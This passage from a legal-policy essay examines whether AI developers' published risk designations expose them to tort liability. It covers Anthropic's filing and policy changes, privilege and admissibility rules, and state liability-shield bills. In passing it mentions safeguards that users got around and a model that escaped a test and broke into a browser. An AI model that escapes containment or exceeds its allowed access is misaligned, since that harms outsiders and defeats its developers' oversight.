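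This is a different chilling effect from the one Ramakrishnan describes. Anthropic fears what officials may do about its opinions and refusals, whereas victims in a tort suit would be interested in what it knew. A company could protect itself from political retaliation by saying less about policy while still publishing every test result.

The filing also contains statements that victims would like to quote. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" capabilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people seeking chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons. It conceded that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people had already got around them. In May 2025 it had said only that it could not rule out the need for stronger protection. The two statements concern different models,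 and "meaningful assistance" to any malicious actor differs from significant help for someone with basic training. Even so, a jury would probably see the 2026 wording as much closer to a finding than the 2025 wording.

Anthropic was this frank partly because securities law penalizes misleading omissions. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors who lose money can sue if a registration statement contains a material untruth or omits a fact needed to keep it from being misleading, without having to prove that the company intended to deceive them. This gives a developer a reason to disclose dangers that it might otherwise leave out of its documents because of tort law.

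That kind of pressure also distorts disclosure. A company that fears omitting something will include everything, and a reader of Anthropic's 69,800-word filing may struggle to tell which dangers the company thinks are serious. Critics also found the filing less candid than its length suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played down the danger and treated keeping models aligned with human intentions as a mostly routine problem. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. Securities law protects shareholders, so it leads companies to disclose the facts that affect the share price. A catastrophe would certainly affect it, but a model's modest contribution to a harm that nobody could trace might not.

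The filing is weak evidence against a general chilling effect, because it shows one unusual company at a time when disclosure has the greatest legal benefit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which Delaware law requires to balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. It has also built its reputation on warning about AI. A less prominent developer with no plans to sell shares would not face the same duty or expectations.

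### Why did Anthropic change its policy?

When Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, it withdrew its promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. If fear of being sued were making developers retreat from firm commitments, one would expect to see signs of it in this change.

Anthropic gave different reasons. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review for the research organisation GovAI, identify competition as the main one. The overall risk from AI depends on every leading developer, so Anthropic thought that if it slowed down alone, less responsible companies might take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund do not list legal liability among the reasons they report.

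Another of Anthropic's reasons was that its old policy discouraged candour. Declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would trigger very expensive protections or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it, which could have given the public a misleading picture of the risk. This is the same problem as Firm B's, except that the burden comes from the company's own rules instead of a court. It suggests that the more a developer has to do after making a designation, the more tempting it is to find that the model falls just short.

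Williams and Freund worry that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, but they think the new arrangement may be more honest. The old text also let the company lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. If Anthropic had kept the promise to pause and relied on this exception, they argue, it would have been tempted to claim that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot.

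Liability may have played a part even though the official explanation does not mention it, because a company that admitted weakening a promise for fear of lawsuits would give claimants another statement to quote. Some of the new wording, such as the description of the roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments", is what a cautious lawyer would suggest. But a company mainly worried about lawsuits would not usually promise to publish regular reports on its overall risk, including its reasons for going ahead. Competition explains the change as a whole better than liability does.

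### What pushes the other way

Tort liability is only one influence on how candid developers are. Statutes such as SB 53 forbid the largest developers to stay silent, but leave them free to raise thresholds and write vaguely. Hospitals offer a rough precedent. The body that accredits American hospitals has required them to tell patients about unanticipated outcomes since 2001, and in a survey soon afterwards about 70% of hospitals had increased the number of errors they disclosed over two years. Yet López and colleagues found that patients were still not told about many adverse events.

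Customers can reward frankness. A company that builds a laboratory assistant on someone else's model needs to know what the model can do, and may prefer a supplier that tells it. The State of AI, a news site, argues that Anthropic's willingness to name dangers has long helped distinguish its product. But companies can earn a reputation for safety by appearing careful, which does not always require them to publish bad results. Ramakrishnan sees market pressure mainly as a reason for companies to avoid discovering risks. A customer who wants a powerful model may also go to a rival that has no filters.

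Outside evaluators may not speak up when a developer stays silent. Ramakrishnan points out that they depend on developers' voluntary cooperation for access to the models, and that many of their staff used to work for the same companies. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report risks losing access to the next model. Researchers who need no permission are in a stronger position. The New Mexico jury heard evidence from academics who had tested how well Meta kept its promises to protect children, according to NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *EVIDENCE FROM CCS RESEARCH CENTER IMPACTS LANDMARK RULING* (2026). Anyone can test a public chatbot's filters, but outsiders can't test the version without safety training that Anthropic's staff examined.

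Employees are probably the biggest threat to a company that stays silent. Arturo Bejar, a former Meta executive, was a key witness in New Mexico's case against the company, and SB 53 protects some AI safety staff who report violations to the state. Suppose Firm B has tested its model, added safeguards and said nothing, and that its chance of being held liable after an attack is 45% if its records stay secret but 80% if they come out. Silence still costs the firm less than publishing unless the chance of the records coming out is above about 71%.

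That threshold falls sharply if concealment leads to punitive damages. If the jury doubled the award whenever concealed records came out, as the Los Angeles jury in effect did, publishing would be cheaper once the chance of exposure passed about 22%. A firm with hundreds of employees, some of whom joined because they care about safety, could easily face a higher chance than that, though a firm with a dozen loyal employees might not.

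## Which legal protections would keep designations candid, and who would pay for them?

Legislators could make silence less attractive by limiting what claimants can do with a designation. They could let developers keep their safety reviews secret, keep the designation out of evidence, or reduce the liability of developers that meet certain standards. A developer could also try to protect itself by writing that a designation admits nothing. Each method takes something different away from injured people:

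| Design | What it protects | What victims can still use | How a developer could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Confidential reviews and drafts | The published designation and the underlying facts | Call ordinary testing a confidential review |
| Inadmissibility | The designation, at trial | Test data, messages and witnesses | Put the damaging facts only in the protected document |
| Safe harbour or presumption | The developer's money | Proof of recklessness or intent, or evidence that rebuts the presumption | Write an easy safety plan or pick a lenient certifier |
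| Disclaimer | Very little | Almost everything | Attach the same disclaimer to every model |

### Secret safety reviews

A privilege lets a party refuse to hand over evidence even if it is relevant. Developers would probably want the self-critical analysis privilege, which protects an organisation's frank reviews of its own work. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a patient's estate sued for malpractice and asked for the minutes of meetings where hospital staff had discussed the death. A federal trial judge in Washington, D.C. refused the request because he thought doctors would not criticise each other's work constructively if they expected a malpractice lawyer to quote them.

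Courts have been reluctant to extend this protection to companies. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman wanted the minutes of safety committee meetings held on his ship before his accident. The Ninth Circuit held that the privilege, if it existed at all, did not cover routine safety reviews. It reasoned that companies have many other motives for holding such reviews, including avoiding accidents and lawsuits, and would rarely stop because a claimant might read the minutes. In 2000 the same court said it had never recognised the privilege.

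Model testing is more like the ship's safety meetings than the doctors' review of a death, because developers test before anyone is hurt and their frameworks usually require it. The Ninth Circuit also said that the privilege could cover a document only if the organisation had expected to keep it confidential and had done so. That rules out a published system card, so the privilege could cover at most the drafts and discussions behind a designation. If it did, victims could quote the published designation but could not get the records that might show it was dishonest.

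Firm A would have even less chance in a California court. The state's Evidence Code lets only the legislature create privileges, and the Court of Appeal refused to recognise this one in *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996). Federal courts generally apply state privilege law to state tort claims, so moving the case to federal court would not help.

Having lawyers supervise the tests would add little protection, since the scores would still not be privileged. A related rule protects documents that a party prepared because of litigation. After hackers stole customers' data from Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers commissioned a report from the security company Mandiant. A federal court ordered the bank to hand it over, because Mandiant would have written much the same report without a lawsuit. A court would probably treat an evaluation that a developer runs before every launch the same way.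 Tests that Firm A's lawyers ordered after the September attack to prepare its defence would be more likely to be protected.

### What aviation and medicine protect

Congress protects some safety reports by keeping them out of court. In a suit for damages over an accident, neither side may use any part of the report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates crashes. Courts apply this rule to the Board's conclusions about the cause, but they generally admit its investigators' factual reports. The families of crash victims can therefore use the measurements and flight data but have to hire their own experts to explain them.

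This trade-off is reasonable because the investigators are independent of the airline and publish the facts. AI models have no equivalent investigators, so if Congress copied the rule for designations, courts would exclude a document written by the likely defendant, and no public body would supply the facts instead.

Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send an analysis of its own error to a registered patient safety organisation, and claimants generally cannot obtain that analysis or use it as evidence. They can still get the patient's medical records and anything the hospital collected separately. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Florida held that a hospital could not use the Act to withhold incident reports that state law required it to make.

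A similar law for AI could let developers send frank analyses of near misses to a neutral body, while test results and conversation logs stayed available to victims. By the Florida court's reasoning, the law's protection would not cover the risk summaries that California requires. Developers would be tempted to send everything through the protected channel, so the drafters would have to define carefully which records are not protected.

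Pilots have another kind of protection, a confidential reporting system that NASA has run for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and hazards, and NASA removes their names before adding the reports to a database. The FAA does not use the reports to punish anyone, except over accidents and crimes. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can also usually avoid a suspension. It helps that pilots report to NASA rather than to the FAA, which can suspend their licences.

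This would be hard to copy for companies because only a few build the most capable models. An anonymous report about a model that broke into a browser after 29 hours would identify OpenAI at once. The system would suit individual employees better. Unlike a designation, confidential reports would also not warn the public.

### Shields for developers that follow the rules

Most American proposals for AI would protect developers from liability instead of protecting their documents. They differ in what a developer has to do to qualify, and in how badly it can behave before it loses protection:

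| Proposal | Protection | Condition | Exceptions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's private governance plan, 2025 | No tort liability for users' misuse | Certification by a licensed private body | Recklessness, deceit, gross negligence | Proposal |
| California SB 813, original text | Complete defence to injury and property claims | Certification by a private body | Intentional misconduct | Dropped in 2025 |
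| California SB 813, as amended in 2025 | Rebuttable presumption of due care | Same | Contrary evidence | Dropped before enactment |
| Illinois SB 3444 | No liability for the largest disasters | Published safety protocol and test report | Intent, recklessness | Back in committee since May 2026 |
| Texas AI act | Defence to state penalties under the act | Among others, finding the violation through testing | Private suits unaffected | In force since January 2026 |

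The policy researcher Dean Ball explains the idea behind the California bill in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He proposes that a government commission would license several private bodies to set standards and audit developers every year. A certified developer would not be liable in tort when a user misuses its model. It would remain liable if its model escaped from a test and harmed outsiders, so the plan would not have protected OpenAI from a tort claim over the Hugging Face attack.

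Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone, whose providers do not pay when a customer commits fraud. In tort cases, courts consider which harms a company could have foreseen, and he thinks this test doesn't work for a product that can help with almost anything. He also objects that untrained jurors would write the first safety standards, and that claimants would sue the richest company involved rather than the most culpable one.

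Ball's comparison with a telephone company is weaker for a designated model. A telephone company does not test whether its network helps novices make weapons, or announce that it cannot rule this out. Firm A's designation identifies one of the many dangers that worry Ball, so a court could hold the firm responsible for that danger without making it responsible for every use of its model.

To stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier, Ball would let the commission revoke a certifier's licence, which would remove protection from every company it had certified. Careful companies would then have a reason to avoid lax certifiers, but the commission might hesitate to use such a drastic penalty. Ball accepts that a legislature could choose a weaker protection, such as a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care.

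California's SB 813 began as a bill along these lines. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), its sponsor was Fathom, an organisation that hoped to become a certifier itself and where Ball was a fellow. A group of academics and other experts supported the bill because they thought independent specialists could keep up with AI better than a government agency could. Consumer lawyers and child-safety advocates opposed the shield. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, an industry group, also opposed the bill because they found its terms vague and feared that industry would have too little say.

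The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed in April 2025 to replace the complete defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care. A claimant could have rebutted the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The biosecurity tester's June message about the filters might well have been enough, and the victims would at least have argued that the May designation was too. The presumption would therefore have been least useful to a developer that kept candid records.

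The legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that later versions dropped the presumption as well. The bill became law on 9 September 2026 and takes effect in January. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney describes it as a voluntary framework for independent assessments of AI systems. A developer that gets a good assessment can still offer it to a court as evidence of care, but the jury can disagree.

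**Illinois.** SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have covered harms that a model caused or materially enabled, if they killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would not be liable for such harms unless it caused them "intentionally or recklessly". To qualify, it would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a summary of its test results at release. The protocol would have to contain capability thresholds, but the developer would choose them. A developer could also qualify by accepting the EU's code of practice or agreeing to let a federal agency test its models.

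Because of the size threshold, victims of a larger attack may recover less than victims of a smaller one. If the September attack, carried out with a biological weapon, seriously injures 99 people who lose $4 million each, they can recover $396 million by proving that the developer's negligence caused their injuries. If it seriously injures 100, their losses total $400 million, but proving negligence is no longer enough and they may recover nothing.

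The exception for recklessness would also make designations riskier to publish. Recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a known, serious risk, and a designation is good evidence that the developer knew of the risk. Firm A's announcement would therefore help victims prove recklessness, the only kind of claim they had left. Firm B could set a threshold that its model would never reach, follow its own protocol, publish its scores and probably keep the shield. A law meant to reward transparency could therefore punish the more candid firm.

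*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported SB 3444, telling Wired that the approach would reduce serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Until then OpenAI had mostly resisted restrictive bills, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). Anthropic opposed the bill and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that it would be very hard to prove intent in a case involving AI. Gabriel Weil of Touro University objected that developers would get nearly total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement.

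The bill never left the state Senate, which sent it back to committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic both supported and the governor signed on 6 July. It is the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains. The audits start in 2028, and only public authorities can enforce the law, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

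The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (2025) bans a short list of practices, such as building a system in order to encourage violence or discriminate unlawfully. A company has a defence if it found its own violation through testing, or through an internal review while substantially following a recognised framework such as NIST's. This rewards companies for looking for problems, as supporters of candour want. But the defence applies only to penalties that the state's Attorney General seeks under the act, so it would not protect Firm A from claims by the victims of the attack.

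**Congress.** Ball also wrote a bill that gives developers no legal shield. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, and it endorses tort law as better suited than fixed rules to governing fast-moving technology. A developer would have to treat the first time a model reached one of its danger thresholds as a "critical safety incident", the same category as the theft of a model's weights. It is unclear whether this would cover a developer saying "we cannot rule out" that a model has reached a threshold. If it did not, developers would have a new reason to say that instead of confirming that the model had reached it.

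The draft does not appear to have advanced in Congress, but a federal shield is still under discussion. In *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California's AI rules*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, Ball said the easiest goal for the industry to agree on was a federal standard that shields developers from most liability.

### Can a company disclaim its own designation?

A developer can write "this designation is not an admission" without a new law, but a court would almost certainly admit the designation anyway, because the rule on opposing-party statements applies whether or not the speaker meant to admit anything. The developer's terms of service might bind a customer, but they cannot bind a stranger whom the customer attacks.

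A disclaimer can still affect how much weight the designation gets. The most useful kind explains what the company has and has not concluded. "We have not found that the model meets the threshold" is a factual statement about the company's view that victims would have to address, whereas "Nothing in this document may be used in court" has no effect on them. Even the first sentence would carry less weight if the company put it on every system card, because jurors would have no reason to think it described the particular model.

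Disclaimers protect a firm better when they qualify promises, such as Anthropic's roadmap goals, than when they accompany statements of what the firm knows. If Firm A disclaims responsibility for a danger it has just described, it still knew about the danger. Regulators are also unlikely to accept small print that contradicts a headline, and the Federal Trade Commission has long taken the view that such small print does not cure a misleading claim.

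A disclaimer has more force when the law supports it. Federal rules require medical device manufacturers to report certain injuries, but under those rules a report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused the injury. A similar rule for designations would barely weaken victims' cases, since "we cannot rule out" is already weak evidence of a capability. But victims would still use the announcement to prove that the developer had notice of the risk, so the rule would do little to reassure a nervous developer.

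### What injured people would lose

Victims of a misused model have much less information than its developer. A designation may be the only dated, plain-language document that shows what the company feared before the attack. If a judge excludes it, the victims have to hire experts to work out what the company knew from technical records. That might cost $500,000, which is a small part of a $400 million claim but half of a single family's $1 million claim.

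A safe harbour takes more from victims, because they lose the claim itself. The loss then falls on them, their insurers and the taxpayers who pay for their care. One reader of Hyperdimensional, Ball's newsletter, argued that this puts the cost in the wrong place, since the developer, unlike a bystander, can make its model safer. Ball replied that it is seriously doubtful whether tort liability makes companies more careful at all, and that juries should not decide such technical questions. His first point is important, but it would support better regulation at least as strongly as it supports protection from liability.

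The California Senate Judiciary Committee made the fullest case against the original SB 813. It argued that a certified developer would have little financial reason to look for new dangers, and safety would become a "check-the-box" exercise. Certifiers would be tempted to lower their standards to win customers. Companies that used a certified model would also have a reason not to examine it, because they would lose protection only if someone proved that they had caused harm intentionally.

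AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), a commentary sceptical of relying on tort law for AI, also warns of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of making their products safer. SB 3444 invited this, because a developer had to follow its protocol only until it released the model. Firm A could have ignored a filter failure in June without breaching that condition, although the victims could have argued that doing so was reckless.

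The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that companies can benefit from good standards without a liability shield. A shield matters only when the standards were too low or the jury would otherwise have found the company careless, which is when victims most need to be able to sue.

Supporters of protection would answer that a designation can't help victims if the developer is too afraid to publish it. This is a good argument if the fear is strong, but the harm that protection does to victims is much easier to see than the gain in candour.

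A legislature that insisted on a shield could make developers pay into a compensation fund like the one the United States has had for certain vaccine injuries since the 1980s. A tax on each dose finances that fund, and injured people do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Ball cites estimates that about 85% of the money reaches the injured, compared with roughly half in ordinary tort cases. Victims of an attack would still have to show that a model had contributed to it, and covering a catastrophe would take far more money than covering occasional vaccine injuries.

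### A middle rule

A compromise would protect the designation but not the facts behind it. It might read: *In a suit for damages, evidence that the defendant designated a model is not admissible to prove that the defendant was negligent. The claimant may obtain the test results, internal analyses and messages on which the designation was based.* This rule would resemble the one on subsequent remedial measures, except that it would cover a step the company took before anyone was hurt.

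Suppose the attacker used Firm A's model. The victims could still quote the May announcement in their complaint, which would help them survive an early request to dismiss the case. If the case went ahead, Firm A would have to hand over its test records, including the June message. To allow the quotation, the drafters would have to avoid the wording of the crash-report law, which forbids any use of a report in the lawsuit.

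At trial the jury would see the test scores and the message but would not hear the words "high-risk in biology". That seems fair to both sides, because the message is better evidence of what the firm knew than the announcement, and the firm would avoid the misunderstanding that a label can cause.

One problem is notice, which is part of proving negligence. If the rule admits the announcement to prove notice, the victims keep their best use of a designation, but Firm A has little reason to be more open. If the rule excludes it for that purpose, the victims depend on the internal analyses. These may be just as damaging to the firm, so staff might start writing less in them, and the chilling effect would fall on the test report instead of the system card.

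The other problem is that Firm A's main defence is its filters. Once it presents them as proof of its care, the victims will ask why it thought they were necessary, and a judge would probably let them use the announcement to answer that. The rule would therefore give the most protection to the least deserving developers, those that designated a model and then did too little, because they would have no good safeguards to present and could keep their designations out of evidence.

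This problem would be smaller if the protection applied only when the developer had published the designation before release and put the safeguards it announced into operation. A developer that published a warning and ignored it would then get no protection. The protection could also end if the company's records showed that its staff had already found the capability when it wrote "we cannot rule out". Firm A would probably qualify on the facts in May.

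Now suppose the attacker used Firm B's model. Firm B never made a designation, so the rule would not protect it, and the victims could obtain its test scores. The rule excludes only the defendant's own designation, so the victims could also use Firm A's announcement against Firm B, subject to the hearsay rule. Firm B would have to hand over its records whether or not it published a designation, so publishing one would add less to its risk than it does now. Firm B would therefore gain less by staying silent than in the earlier example, but only if courts actually made companies hand over their records.

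The rule would do nothing about a developer that never tested its model, because there would be no records to obtain. That would require a separate duty to test models and keep the results, which California's law and the EU's impose only in part. Some results would also be dangerous to publish, since they might show which questions a model answers best. Ball's draft statute addresses a similar problem. Under it, courts could order the disclosure of confidential material a developer had submitted to federal agencies only under a protective order, which keeps the material from the public.

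A state could not easily adopt the rule alone, because a federal court there would still follow the federal rules of evidence and might admit the designation. Congress could bind state and federal courts, but not a court in Germany, where the victims could quote the May announcement in full.
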